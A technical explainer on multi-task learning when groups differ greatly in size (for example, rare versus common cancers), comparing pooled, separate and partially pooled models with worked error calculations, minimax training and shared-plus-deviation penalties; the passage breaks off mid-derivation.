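# Multi-task learning across groups of unequal size: shared parameters, overfitting on small groups, and group-sparsity penalties

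## Groups as tasks: the three kinds of model

Multi-task learning is a family of methods that train several prediction models together, so that the data for one model also influence the others. It can be used to make predictions for groups of people of very unequal size. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long its cancer patients will survive, and has records for 6,000 patients with breast cancer, 3,900 with lung cancer and 100 with a rare blood cancer. It could train one model on all 10,000 patients and use it for everyone. It could train a separate model for each cancer, but the rare cancer's model would then have only 100 patients to learn from. Or it could train three models jointly, so that the rare cancer's model also learns from any general patterns of survival among the other 9,900 patients.

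*Pretraining and the Lasso* (Craig, Pilanci and colleagues, 2024) describes a study with Genentech that compared a single "pancancer" model with separate models for each cancer, using about 2,000 measurements per patient. The two approaches predicted about equally well, though the single model did slightly better for cancers with fewer patients, such as head and neck. Craig and colleagues then designed a method that blends the two, in which a number α between 0 and 1 sets how far each cancer's model may depart from the overall one. Setting α = 1 gives fully separate models, and α = 0 gives very nearly the overall model.

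### Basic terms

A group is a set of people or cases whose data may follow its own pattern, such as patients with one type of cancer, speakers of one language, or members of an ethnic group. A task is one prediction problem. Treating groups as tasks means treating prediction within each group as a separate problem, so the hospital has three tasks with the same outcome, survival, but different patients.

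Training data are past cases, each with a list of features $x$ (age, blood results, mutations) and a known outcome $y$. A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the results: $f(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. A loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. When the outcome is a quantity, the usual loss is the squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$. Survival studies use a loss that can also handle patients who were still alive when the records ended. Training means finding the coefficients that give the smallest average loss on the training data.

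A model with a small average loss on the training data can still predict poorly. With 2,000 features and only 100 patients, a linear model can usually match all 100 outcomes exactly, even if no feature is related to survival, because it has so many free coefficients. This is called overfitting. The model fits chance patterns in the sample, so its error is higher on new patients than on the training data. A model's excess error is the difference between its error on new cases and the lowest error any model could reach.

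The standard protection is a penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages large or numerous coefficients. The penalty $\rho\|w\|^2$, a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients, shrinks all of them towards zero. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values instead, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero; the features with nonzero coefficients form the model's support. The number $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts choose it by validation: they hold back part of the data, train on the rest with several values of $\rho$, and keep the value with the lowest error on the held-back part. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held back each time. If each part is a tenth of the data, a group of 100 patients has only ten people in each part, so the choice of $\rho$ is noisy for small groups.

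### Three objectives in one notation

Number the groups $s = 1, \dots, k$. Group $s$ has $n_s$ training cases, and $n$ is the total. The coefficients for group $s$ form a vector $w_s$, and these vectors side by side make a matrix $W$ with one row per feature and one column per group. For the hospital it might look like this, with invented coefficients for a score in which higher means a greater risk of death:

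| Feature | Breast | Lung | Rare blood cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Albumin in the blood | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Mutation in gene A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Weekday of admission | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Age and albumin help predict survival in every cancer, gene A helps only in lung cancer, and the weekday doesn't help in any. Craig and colleagues similarly treat the features of real data as a mixture of common, individual and noise features, and they allow a common feature to have a different coefficient in each group.

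Write $L_s(w)$ for the average loss of the coefficients $w$ on the training cases of group $s$, and let $a_s$ be the weight of group $s$ in the objective, with all the weights adding up to 1. The pooled model has a single vector $w$ for everyone, so all the columns of $W$ are identical:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{s=1}^{k} a_s L_s(w) + \rho\|w\|^2$$

Separate models solve one problem per group, each with that group's data only:

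$$\min_{w_s}\ L_s(w_s) + \rho_s\|w_s\|^2 \qquad \text{for each } s$$

The multi-task model fits all the columns at once, under a penalty $\Omega$ on the whole matrix:

$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{s=1}^{k} a_s L_s(w_s) + \rho\,\Omega(W)$$

The choice of $\Omega$ determines how much the groups share. If $\Omega(W)$ is the sum of the $\|w_s\|^2$, no term involves more than one group, so the problem splits into $k$ smaller ones and each group gets a separate model. If $\Omega$ is infinite whenever two columns differ, all groups get the same pooled model. Multi-task methods use penalties between these extremes. Some split each $w_s$ into a shared part and a group-specific deviation, and penalise the deviations. Others use the $\ell_{2,1}$ penalty, which keeps or drops each feature for all groups together.

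The pooled model estimates 2,000 coefficients from 10,000 patients, while separate models estimate 6,000, including 2,000 from only the 100 patients with the rare cancer. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) restates the known result that separate models would always be preferable if every group had unlimited data, so the only reason to share is that samples are limited. Sharing can also cause negative transfer, in which joint training makes a group's predictions worse than training on that group's data alone would.

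*Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification* (Oneto, Elders and colleagues, 2018) describes the problems with the two simpler choices. The pooled approach "may learn a model which better represents the largest group", while independent models "may overfit minority groups".

### Averaging over people or over groups

The weights $a_s$ determine what "accurate" means. If every person counts equally, then $a_s = n_s/n$, and the hospital's three cancers get 60%, 39% and 1% of the weight. If every group counts equally, then $a_s = 1/k$, and each cancer gets a third. Suppose one model errs on 10% of patients in each of the two common cancers and 50% in the rare one, while another errs on 12% and 20%. The first model has the lower error rate averaged over people (10.4% versus 12.1%), but the second has the lower rate averaged over groups (14.7% versus 23.3%).

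Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, list both averages among the objectives a designer might choose, and they want the designer to choose openly. Oneto and colleagues average over groups throughout, even when they train the pooled model. One of their data sets is Adult, a standard benchmark for predicting whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. White people make up 85.5% of it, and the smallest of its five racial groups, labelled "Other", makes up 0.8%. Under equal group weights, one person in the smallest group counts as much as about 107 White people. The pooled model in those experiments is therefore already corrected for group size, which makes it a stronger baseline for small groups than a model trained on all the records without reweighting. The remark about the largest group best fits the uncorrected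 model.

Weighting the groups equally makes the average loss noisier. If the loss varies from patient to patient with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each cancer, the average over groups has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}\sum_s \frac{1}{n_s}$, which for the hospital is about $\sigma^2/863$. The average over 10,000 patients is then as noisy as a plain average over 863, because 100 of them carry a third of the weight. The weighted model is also still a pooled model, restricted to one coefficient per feature for all patients.

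The weights also matter for separate models. The joint objective then splits into one problem per group, and dividing each problem by $a_s$ shows that group $s$ has a penalty of strength $\rho/a_s$. With equal group weights, that strength is $3\rho$ for every cancer. With equal weight per person, it is $1.7\rho$ for breast cancer and $100\rho$ for the rare one, so the same $\rho$ penalizes the smallest group's model far more heavily.

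### Two meanings of "group"

Papers in this field use the word "group" for sets of people, coefficients or tasks. In the table of coefficients above, a group of people is a column. In the l2,1 penalty, also called the group-sparsity penalty, a group is a row, which holds all the coefficients of one feature. *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression* (2020) uses both senses within a few lines, in "group classifier" and in "group regularization", its name for the l2,1 norm. Its printed formula also swaps rows and columns. The formula adds up the lengths of the tasks' vectors, but the effect the text attributes to it, a similar pattern of zeros across tasks, comes from adding up the lengths of the features' vectors. In *Learning task structure via sparsity grouped multitask learning* (2017), a group is a set of tasks that have the same support. It usually helps to ask whether a group's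 members are cases, coefficients or tasks.

### Where the idea came from

Statisticians used the three kinds of model before machine learning did, and call them complete pooling, no pooling and partial pooling. *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling* (Gelman, 2005) compares them on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across the 85 counties of Minnesota. Complete pooling gives every county the same estimate, which is useless for finding the dangerous ones. No pooling gives an implausibly high average for Lac qui Parle County, where the survey had measured only two houses. The multilevel model, which does partial pooling, gives each county its own baseline but treats the baselines as draws from a common distribution. This pulls the estimates for counties with little data towards the rest. When Gelman removed single houses and predicted them from the others, the typical errors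 on the logarithmic scale were 0.84 for complete pooling, 0.86 for no pooling and 0.79 for the multilevel model. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from a measurement of soil uranium in each county, which the multilevel model includes and the complete-pooling model, as Gelman writes it, does not.

In machine learning, the idea began with tasks that were different questions about the same cases. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained neural networks with several outputs and one shared hidden layer, where the network forms its own features. One network predicted the risk of death for 14,199 pneumonia patients, and its extra outputs were the results of 35 laboratory tests. Doctors usually run these tests only after admission, so they could not be inputs to a model used to decide whom to admit, but predicting them pushed the hidden layer towards a better description of the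 patient. The error fell at all five cut-offs Caruana checked, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. Extra tasks of this kind add labels for the same patients, whereas extra groups add new patients, who may differ from the first ones.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) derives how many examples each task needs when neural networks learn a common set of features. The number scales like $a + b/k$, where $k$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is roughly what a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ reflects how many possible feature sets there are to search. If $a$ were 50 and $b$ were 5,000, a single task would need about 5,050 examples, while 100 related tasks would need about 100 each. The formula assumes that every task has the same number of examples, so it does not directly describe data from a hospital where one cancer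 is rare.

Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil brought the idea to linear models in 2004, with a penalty that keeps each task's coefficients close to a common mean. Fairness research later extended the idea from tasks to demographic groups. Dwork and colleagues proposed a classifier for each group, and to help small groups they also trained each classifier on the other groups' data at a reduced weight. Oneto and colleagues, with Pontil among them, then applied the 2004 method with gender and race as the tasks. They wrote that they knew of only one earlier fairness paper that used multi-task learning, the one by Dwork and colleagues. *Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (2021), which estimates coefficients for each group and has $k + 2$ tuning parameters, notes that nearly all fairness methods still fit a single set of parameters.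 *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) applies multi-task learning to demographic groups when judging whether online posts are toxic.

Because several fields arrived at the same options, the names differ:

| Source | One model for everyone | One model per group or task | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelman | complete pooling | no pooling | partial pooling, multilevel model |
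| Caruana | (none) | single task learning | multitask learning |
| Dwork and colleagues | coupled classifier | decoupled classifiers | decoupled classifiers with transfer learning |
| Oneto and colleagues | single task learning | independent task learning | multitask learning |
| Craig and colleagues | overall model | individual models | pretrained lasso |

"Single task learning" means separate models in Caruana's paper and the pooled model in the paper by Oneto and colleagues, so a reported gain over "single task learning" may refer to either baseline.

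## How a pooled model and separate models each fail a small group

A pooled model fits a small group badly because its coefficients mostly describe the majority, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't fix this. If the small group gets its own model, it has too few people to estimate the coefficients accurately, though this error shrinks as the group grows. Which problem is worse depends on how much the groups differ, how many people the small group has and how noisy the outcome is.

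### An example with two groups

Suppose there are 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority. In both groups, each person has $d = 50$ independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome for a person in group $s$ is $y = x \cdot \beta_s + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. The groups differ only in their true coefficients, $\beta_1$ for the majority and $\beta_2$ for the minority. The squared distance $D = \|\beta_1 - \beta_2\|^2$ measures this difference. If it is spread evenly over the features, $D = 1$ means that each coefficient differs by about 0.14.

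A model with coefficients $w$ has an average squared error of $1 + \|w - \beta_s\|^2$ on new people from group $s$. The 1 comes from noise that no model can predict, so the excess error is the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the group's true ones.

### The pooled model

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sums of $x x^\top$ over the majority's and the minority's training cases. The pooled least-squares estimate is

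$$\hat w = (S_1 + S_2)^{-1}\Big(S_1\beta_1 + S_2\beta_2 + \sum_i x_i \varepsilon_i\Big).$$

Since the features are independent with variance 1, $S_1$ is close to $900I$ and $S_2$ is close to $100I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The estimate is therefore roughly $0.9\beta_1 + 0.1\beta_2$ plus noise. The squared distance from this weighted average to the majority's vector is about $0.01D$, and to the minority's about $0.81D$. Noise in the 1,000 outcomes adds about 0.05 to each group's excess error, and chance variation in the features adds about $0.005D$. With $D = 1$, the excess error is about 0.87 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority.

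With 90,000 people in the majority and 10,000 in the minority, the noise would almost vanish, but the minority's excess error would still be about 0.81. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) derives this bias for any number of groups, for estimates of a policy's effect. A fully pooled estimate converges to the weighted average of the groups' true effects, so its bias for one group is the gap between that average and the group's own effect. The bias is zero for a group whose effect equals the average.

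Adding group membership as an extra feature gives each group its own baseline, but the groups still share one coefficient for every other feature. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) simulated groups of 300 and 100 people with 30 features, where three coefficients were 1 in the large group and 3 in the small one, so that $D = 12$. A model with a group indicator did poorly on the small group. Separate models did well on the large group but worse on the small one.

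### Separate models

If each group has its own least-squares model, there is no bias and the whole excess error comes from noise. For normally distributed features its expected value is exactly

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n_s - d - 1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n_s$ must be larger than $d + 1$. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. For a given set of training features, the errors in the estimated coefficients have covariance $\sigma^2 S_s^{-1}$. In this example the average of $S_s^{-1}$ over random draws of the features is the identity matrix divided by $n_s - d - 1$, and adding up the $d$ diagonal entries gives the formula.

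The majority's own model has an excess error of $50/849$, or about 0.06, and the minority's has $50/49$, or about 1.02. The minority's model also overfits much more. With a noise variance of 1, its average squared error is 0.5 on the 100 people it was trained on and about 2.02 on new people, compared with 0.94 and 1.06 for the majority's model.

The error rises steeply as the group size falls toward the number of features. With 60 people it is $50/9$, or about 5.6. With 51 people the expected error is infinite, and with fewer than 50 the least-squares problem has no unique solution.

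The minority's excess error stays high even when the features are not normally distributed. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that when the true relationship is linear, the worst-case excess error over all coefficient vectors is at least $\sigma^2 d/(n-d+1)$ for every distribution of features, and that least squares is optimal in this worst case. For the minority, this bound is 0.98. A penalty can do better when the true coefficients are small. Predicting the same average outcome for everyone has an excess error of $\|\beta_2\|^2$, so if the features explain less than 1.02 units of the variance in the minority's outcomes, its own least-squares model is worse than using no features at all.

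The problem can be more severe when the outcome is a rare event. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) used 67 covariates to estimate how the risk of dying in hospital differs between ethnic groups. For Native American patients admitted with an overdose and Asian patients admitted with cardiac arrest, the unpenalised estimates of the difference from white patients diverged to about −130 and −78, with standard errors on the order of 100,000. Too few of these patients had died for a finite estimate to exist. A lasso penalty on the differences failed in the opposite direction by setting them all to zero, which gives these patients the same coefficients as white patients. A third estimator, designed to remove the penalty's bias, put the overdose difference at 1.22 on the log-odds scale, or about 3.4 times the odds of death.

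The same two failures appear when each person is a group. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), a study of autistic young people in psychiatric hospitals, describes a pooled model as underfitting and separate models for each patient as overfitting when a patient has few recorded episodes.

### The crossing point

The minority should prefer the pooled model when its bias costs less than the noise it removes. Ignoring the small term for chance variation in the features, this happens when

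$$D < \frac{\dfrac{d}{n_2-d-1} - \dfrac{d}{n-d-1}}{(n_1/n)^2}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1.020 - 0.053}{0.81} \approx 1.2.$$

| $D$ | Minority, pooled | Minority, own model | Majority, pooled | Majority, own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

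The majority also has a crossing point, at $D \approx 0.4$. For $D$ between 0.4 and 1.2, pooling helps the minority and hurts the majority by at most about 0.01. The minority's crossing point falls quickly as the minority grows. With the majority fixed at 900 people, it is about 6.2 for a minority of 60, 1.2 for 100 and 0.43 for 200.

In practice $D$ is unknown, and the obvious estimate, the squared distance between the two separately fitted vectors, is too large by 1.08 on average because both vectors are noisy. Two groups with identical true coefficients would therefore appear to differ by about 1.08, which is close to the crossing point.

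Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, studied how the answer depends on the size of the majority. In their model both groups share one coefficient vector, which each group may rescale by a single number, and the sample sizes grow in proportion to the number of features. They found three cases:

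- If $D \le \sigma^2 d/(n_2-d)$, joint training helps the minority however large the majority is.
- If $D \ge \sigma^2 n_2/(n_2-d)$, it never helps.
- In between, it helps only while the majority stays below a certain size.

In the example, the two thresholds are 1 and 2. The plain pooled model behaves the same way. If $D = 1.5$, the minority's excess error falls from 1.02 to about 0.83 when 75 people from the majority join the training data. The error then rises as more join, and beyond about 290 the minority would do better with a model trained only on its own data. Yang and colleagues suggest adding the other group's data in steps and stopping when performance drops. In 15 tests on text classification with neural networks, this reduced computation by 65% without losing accuracy.

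*When to Transfer* (2025) considers a small group paired with an extremely large one. The gain from the large group's data is greatest when the small group's outcomes are noisy, the large group's are not, and the two groups' coefficients are close. The paper's method uses the large group's data only when the estimated gain is positive.

For classification, Dwork and colleagues derived a similar threshold for the size of the small group. Suppose the difference in accuracy between any two candidate classifiers varies by at most $\Delta$ from one group to another. Their upper bound on the group's error is lowest with no outside data once the group has at least $\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}$ people, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of candidate classifiers and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $\Delta = 0.1$, a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$,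 that is about 3,500 people. Smaller groups should give outside data some weight, but less than their own data.

Compromises such as a blend of the pooled and separate estimates can be more accurate than either, but not for every group. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that pulling groups' estimates towards a common centre can lower the average error over all groups while raising the error for a group whose true value is far from that centre.

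### Giving the minority more weight

An analyst can also keep one model for everyone and give the minority more weight in training. If both groups have equal total weight in the example, each person in the minority counts as much as nine in the majority. The estimate is then about 45% of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, up from 10%. It doesn't reach half because, among only 100 people, some combinations of the 50 features happen to vary very little, and the majority's data still dominate the estimate for those combinations.

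With $D = 1$, reweighting gives the minority an excess error of about 0.48 under a large-sample approximation, compared with 0.87 for the unweighted pooled model and 1.02 for its own model. The majority's error rises from 0.07 to about 0.37, and the part of the error due to noise rises from 0.05 to 0.13. The minority's crossing point moves from 1.2 to about 2.6, so it benefits from a shared model over a wider range of differences.

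Reweighting only moves the shared vector, and no single vector can be close to both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ if they are far apart. The distances from any $w$ to $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ add up to at least $\sqrt{D}$, so at least one group has an excess error of $D/4$ or more. When $D$ is above about 4.1, that error is larger than the 1.02 of a separate model trained on 100 people, even if the shared model is trained on unlimited data.

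#### Minimax training

A minimax objective chooses the weights automatically. It looks for the shared model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

$$\min_{w} \max_{s} L_s(w).$$

In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) train minimax models by solving an equivalent problem. For each weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, they find the model with the smallest weighted loss $\omega L_0 + (1-\omega)L_1$, where $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the losses on the two groups. They then choose the $\omega$ for which this smallest loss is largest. Minimax training is therefore a form of reweighting, so the limit of $D/4$ applies to it too.

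With unlimited data and equal noise in both groups, the minimax model lies halfway between the two vectors. Suppose instead that $D = 1$ and the noise variance is 2 in the minority and 1 in the majority. Halfway between the vectors, the losses are 2.25 for the minority and 1.25 for the majority. Minimax training selects the minority's vector, where both losses are 2. This lowers the minority's loss by 0.25 and raises the majority's by 0.75, because the objective depends only on the larger of the two losses.

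The published version of *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) analyses the objective $(1-\lambda)(\ell_1+\ell_2) + \lambda|\ell_1-\ell_2|$, which penalises the gap between the two groups' losses, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. It equals $2\lambda\max(\ell_1,\ell_2) + (1-2\lambda)(\ell_1+\ell_2)$, so at $\lambda = 1/2$ it is the minimax objective. When $\lambda > 1/2$, the total loss has a negative weight, and training can lower the objective by making predictions worse for the better-off group without improving them for the other.

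Minimax training also needs an accurate comparison of the groups' losses, and training losses are misleading for a small group. In the example with equal group weights and $D = 1$, the minority's average squared error is about 0.89 on its training cases and 1.48 on new ones. The majority's is about 1.28 in training and 1.37 on new cases. An algorithm that compares training losses would rate the majority as worse off and shift weight towards it, although the minority does worse on new cases. Wang and colleagues chose the weight by cross-validation, which avoids this bias, but with 100 people the held-out losses are noisy.

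### When no single model fits both groups

The cost of coupling, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, measures how much a type of model can lose by being shared. For a family of models $\mathcal{C}$, it is the largest possible gap, over all distributions of the data, between the loss of the best single model and the loss of the best set of separate models:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \ell_{\mathcal{D}}(c) - \min_{c_1,\dots,c_k \in \mathcal{C}} \ell_{\mathcal{D}}(c_1,\dots,c_k)\Big].$$

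The single model may use group membership as a feature. Both minima assume unlimited data, so the cost is never negative. If it equals $\phi$, there is a distribution on which any single model gives at least one group a loss at least $\phi$ higher than another model of the same family would.

Dwork and colleagues proved that the cost is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. Their construction for linear regression has two equally large groups and one relevant feature, a yes-or-no test result that is positive for half of each group:

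| Group | Test result $x$ | Outcome $y$ | Best shared linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The separate models, $y = x$ for group A and $y = 1 - x$ for group B, make no errors. A shared model with slope $w$ on the test result has an average squared error of at least $(1-w)^2/4$ in group A and $(1+w)^2/4$ in group B, so at least $(1+w^2)/4$ over both groups. The best choice is $w = 0$, which ignores the test result and has an error of 1/4. This equals the earlier $D/4$, because coding the test result as −1 and 1 to give it variance 1 makes the true coefficients 0.5 and −0.5, so $D = 1$.

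If group A were much larger, the most accurate shared model would have a slope close to 1 and be wrong about nearly everyone in group B. Reweighting could shift the errors to group A or spread them across both groups, but could not make the model accurate for both.

#### The benefit of splitting

The cost of coupling describes the worst distribution, which may look nothing like an analyst's data. Wang and colleagues defined the benefit of splitting for one given distribution and compared the worst-off group under each approach:

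$$\epsilon_{\text{split}} = \min_{h}\max_{s} L_s(h) - \max_{s}\min_{h} L_s(h).$$

These models predict a yes-or-no outcome and do not use group membership. With unlimited data, splitting cannot hurt any group, so $\epsilon_{\text{split}}$ is never negative. In the two-group example, the same definition gives $D/4$ for linear models and excess squared error.

If the model can take any form, the benefit of separate models depends on how much the groups' true rules for predicting the outcome disagree and how much their features overlap. If both groups have the same distribution of features, the benefit under absolute error is exactly half the average disagreement between the two rules. If the features do not overlap at all, the benefit is zero, because a flexible shared model can follow each group's rule where that group's people are. The worked example gives both groups the same distribution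 of features, which is the hardest case for a shared model.

Even when two groups' features barely overlap, a pooled model may be too simple to fit both groups. Wang and colleagues give an example with one feature, where one group is centred at $-\mu$ and has positive outcomes above that point, while the other is centred at $\mu$ and has positive outcomes below it. If a classifier can use only one threshold, the benefit of splitting is 1/2 however far apart the groups are. If it can use an interval, it can predict positive outcomes between $-\mu$ and $\mu$, which is almost perfect for both groups when they are far apart, so the benefit of splitting is close to zero.

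Wang and colleagues also measured the benefit as an average over people. This average can't exceed the minority's share of the population times the average disagreement between the two rules among minority people. With a 10% minority, the benefit is therefore at most 0.1, even if a shared model is wrong about everyone in that group.

#### With limited data

The finite-sample benefit of splitting compares the losses of trained models, rather than ideal ones, on new cases, and it can be negative. In the worked example, the worst-off group has an excess error of about 0.48 under the equally weighted shared model with $D = 1$ and 1.02 under separate models, so the benefit of splitting is about −0.54. With $D = 6$, the shared model's excess error is about 2.2 and the benefit is +1.2.

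Wang and colleagues bounded this quantity from above and below. Four factors enter the bounds:

- how often the two separately trained classifiers disagree
- how similar the groups' features are
- how well the separate classifiers fit their training data
- the complexity of the models relative to the size of the smaller group

Splitting is most likely to help when the classifiers disagree, the features overlap, the training errors are low and both groups are large.

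The bounds rarely settle the question for a small group. The complexity term is

$$4\max_s\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(6n_s) + 2\log(8/\delta)}{n_s}},$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For a linear classifier with 50 features, $V = 51$. With 100 people in the smaller group and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is about 10, although the loss can't be larger than 1. With 8,000 people in each group it is still about 1.5. The theorem identifies factors that matter, but it can't tell an analyst whether to split a data set of this size. Wang and colleagues leave the exact conditions for a positive benefit as an open problem.

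Their experiments on 40 public data sets tested the two factors that matter with plentiful data. They used the first yes-or-no feature in each data set as the group, and each group had at least 8,000 cases. Splitting brought little benefit wherever the two groups' best classifiers were similar. Where they differed, splitting clearly helped logistic regression, but in some cases it helped decision trees, which are more flexible, only a little. Since all the groups were large, the experiments provide little evidence about overfitting in small ones.

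### How the other groups' data limit overfitting

*To Pool or Not To Pool* explains why a shared model overfits a small group less than a model trained only on that group. The usual bounds on overfitting cover every model that training could choose. The paper argues that the other groups' data alone rule out most of these models.

With the data of all the other groups held fixed, training can realistically choose only some shared models once the small group's data arrive. Training will almost certainly not choose a model if its known losses on the other groups, combined with an optimistic guess about its loss on the small group, still give a worse objective than a cautious estimate of the best achievable one. The remaining models all do reasonably well on the other groups. The small group's data can only select among them, so there is less room to fit chance patterns.

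The Rademacher average measures the size of a class of models by how closely the losses of the best-matching model follow plus or minus signs assigned at random to the training cases. A large class can follow random signs well and can therefore overfit. With high probability, the gap between a group's training loss and its loss on new cases is at most twice the Rademacher average plus a term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size.

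In a small illustration with two features, the authors simulated three groups and computed the average for the full class and for each group's restricted class:

| Group size | True coefficients | Full class | Restricted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| 500 | (0.3, 0) | 0.183 | 0.135 |

The largest group gains almost nothing because the smaller groups' data rule out few models. The value falls by 26% for the smallest group and by 39% for the middle group.

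A bound of this kind limits the gap between the loss on training cases and the loss on new ones, but not how high both losses are. In the worked example with $D = 1$, the unweighted pooled model has an average squared error of about 1.69 on the minority's training cases and 1.87 on new ones, a gap of 0.18. The minority's own model has errors of 0.5 and 2.02, a gap of about 1.5. If $D$ were 4, the pooled model's gap would still be only about 0.4, but its error on new minority cases would be 4.3, more than twice that of the group's own model.

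The main experiment in *To Pool or Not To Pool* compared pooled and separate logistic regression models on data with 15 features and three groups that made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the cases. All 15 true coefficients were 0.3 in the largest group, 0.1 in the middle one and 0.2 in the smallest. The experiment used training samples of increasing size, seven repetitions and 20,000 new test cases per group. The pooled models almost always had a lower loss for the two smaller groups. At the largest sample, 32,768 cases in total, the smallest group had about 1,638 cases and its own model finally did better.

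The design favours pooling, particularly for the smallest group, whose coefficients lie between those of the other two. The average of the three groups' coefficients, weighted by group size, is about 0.255, so a pooled model is off by only about 0.055 per coefficient for the smallest group, compared with 0.155 for the middle-sized one. If the smallest group's coefficients lay outside the range of the others, it would reach its crossing point with fewer cases.

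## A shared part plus a specific part for each group

The simplest compromise between one vector for everyone and a separate vector for each group writes each group's coefficients as a sum:

$$w_s = w_0 + v_s.$$

The shared part $w_0$ is the same for all groups, and the specific part $v_s$ is how group $s$ differs from it. For the hospital, $w_0$ might hold the general effects of age and albumin on survival, and the $v_s$ for lung cancer would hold the effect of gene A. The penalties on the two parts determine this split. The data alone can't, because adding a vector to $w_0$ and subtracting it from every $v_s$ leaves all predictions unchanged.

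### Pulling each group toward a common mean

The method that Evgeniou and Pontil proposed in 2004 puts a separate squared penalty on each part:

$$\min_{w_0, v_1, \dots, v_k}\ \sum_{s} a_s L_s(w_0 + v_s) + \rho_0\|w_0\|^2 + \frac{\rho_v}{k}\sum_s \|v_s\|^2.$$

The losses depend only on the sums $w_s$. For any given group vectors, the best shared part is therefore the one that makes the two penalties smallest. Setting the derivative of the penalties with respect to $w_0$ to zero gives

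$$w_0 = \frac{\rho_v}{\rho_v + \rho_0}\,\bar w, \qquad \bar w = \frac{1}{k}\sum_s w_s,$$

which is the average of the group vectors, shrunk towards zero. Putting this back into the objective turns the two penalties into

$$\frac{\rho_v}{k}\sum_s\|w_s - \bar w\|^2 + \frac{\rho_0\rho_v}{\rho_0+\rho_v}\|\bar w\|^2.$$

The first term pulls every group toward the common mean, and the second pulls the mean toward zero. Extreme settings give back the simpler models:

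| Penalty on $w_0$ | Penalty on the $v_s$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| any $\rho_0$ | $\rho_v \to \infty$ | pooled model with penalty $\rho_0$ |
| $\rho_0 \to \infty$ | finite $\rho_v$ | separate models, each with penalty $\rho_v/k$ |
| $\rho_0 = 0$ | finite $\rho_v$ | groups pulled toward their mean, no pull toward zero |
| any $\rho_0$ | $\rho_v = 0$ | separate models without a penalty |

### How much a group's own data count

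Suppose the features are independent with variance 1 and the loss is the squared error. The average training loss of group $s$ is then roughly a constant plus $\|w_s - \hat w_s\|^2$, where $\hat w_s$ is the group's own least-squares estimate. If every person counts equally, so that $a_s = n_s/n$, the best vector for the group given $w_0$ is

$$w_s = \frac{n_s}{n_s+m}\,\hat w_s + \frac{m}{n_s+m}\,w_0, \qquad m = \frac{n\rho_v}{k}.$$

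The shared part has the same influence as $m$ extra people whose data agree with it exactly. With $m = 200$, each group's own data get 97% of the weight in the hospital's breast cancer model, 95% in the lung cancer model, and 33% in the rare cancer model. If a mutation never occurs among the 100 patients with the rare cancer, their data contain no evidence about its effect, so the model uses the shared coefficient.

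When $\rho_0 = 0$, the departures must add up to zero. The shared part is then a weighted average of the separate estimates, with weights proportional to $n_s/(n_s+m)$. For the hospital these are 43%, 42% and 15%, so the rare cancer gets 15% of the weight with only 1% of the patients. As $m$ grows, the weights approach the groups' shares of the patients, and the shared part approaches the pooled model.

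This changes if every group counts equally ($a_s = 1/k$). The group size then cancels out, and each group's own estimate gets the same weight, $1/(1+\rho_v)$. The rare cancer's noisy estimate gets as much weight as the one from 6,000 breast cancer patients. An analyst who wants equal group weights but also wants small groups to borrow more needs a stronger penalty on small groups' departures from the shared part.

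#### The link to hierarchical Bayesian models

The same formula comes out of a model in which each group's true coefficient is a random draw around a shared value, with variance $\tau^2$. The group's own estimate of that coefficient has a variance of about $\sigma^2/n_s$. The best weight on the group's own estimate is

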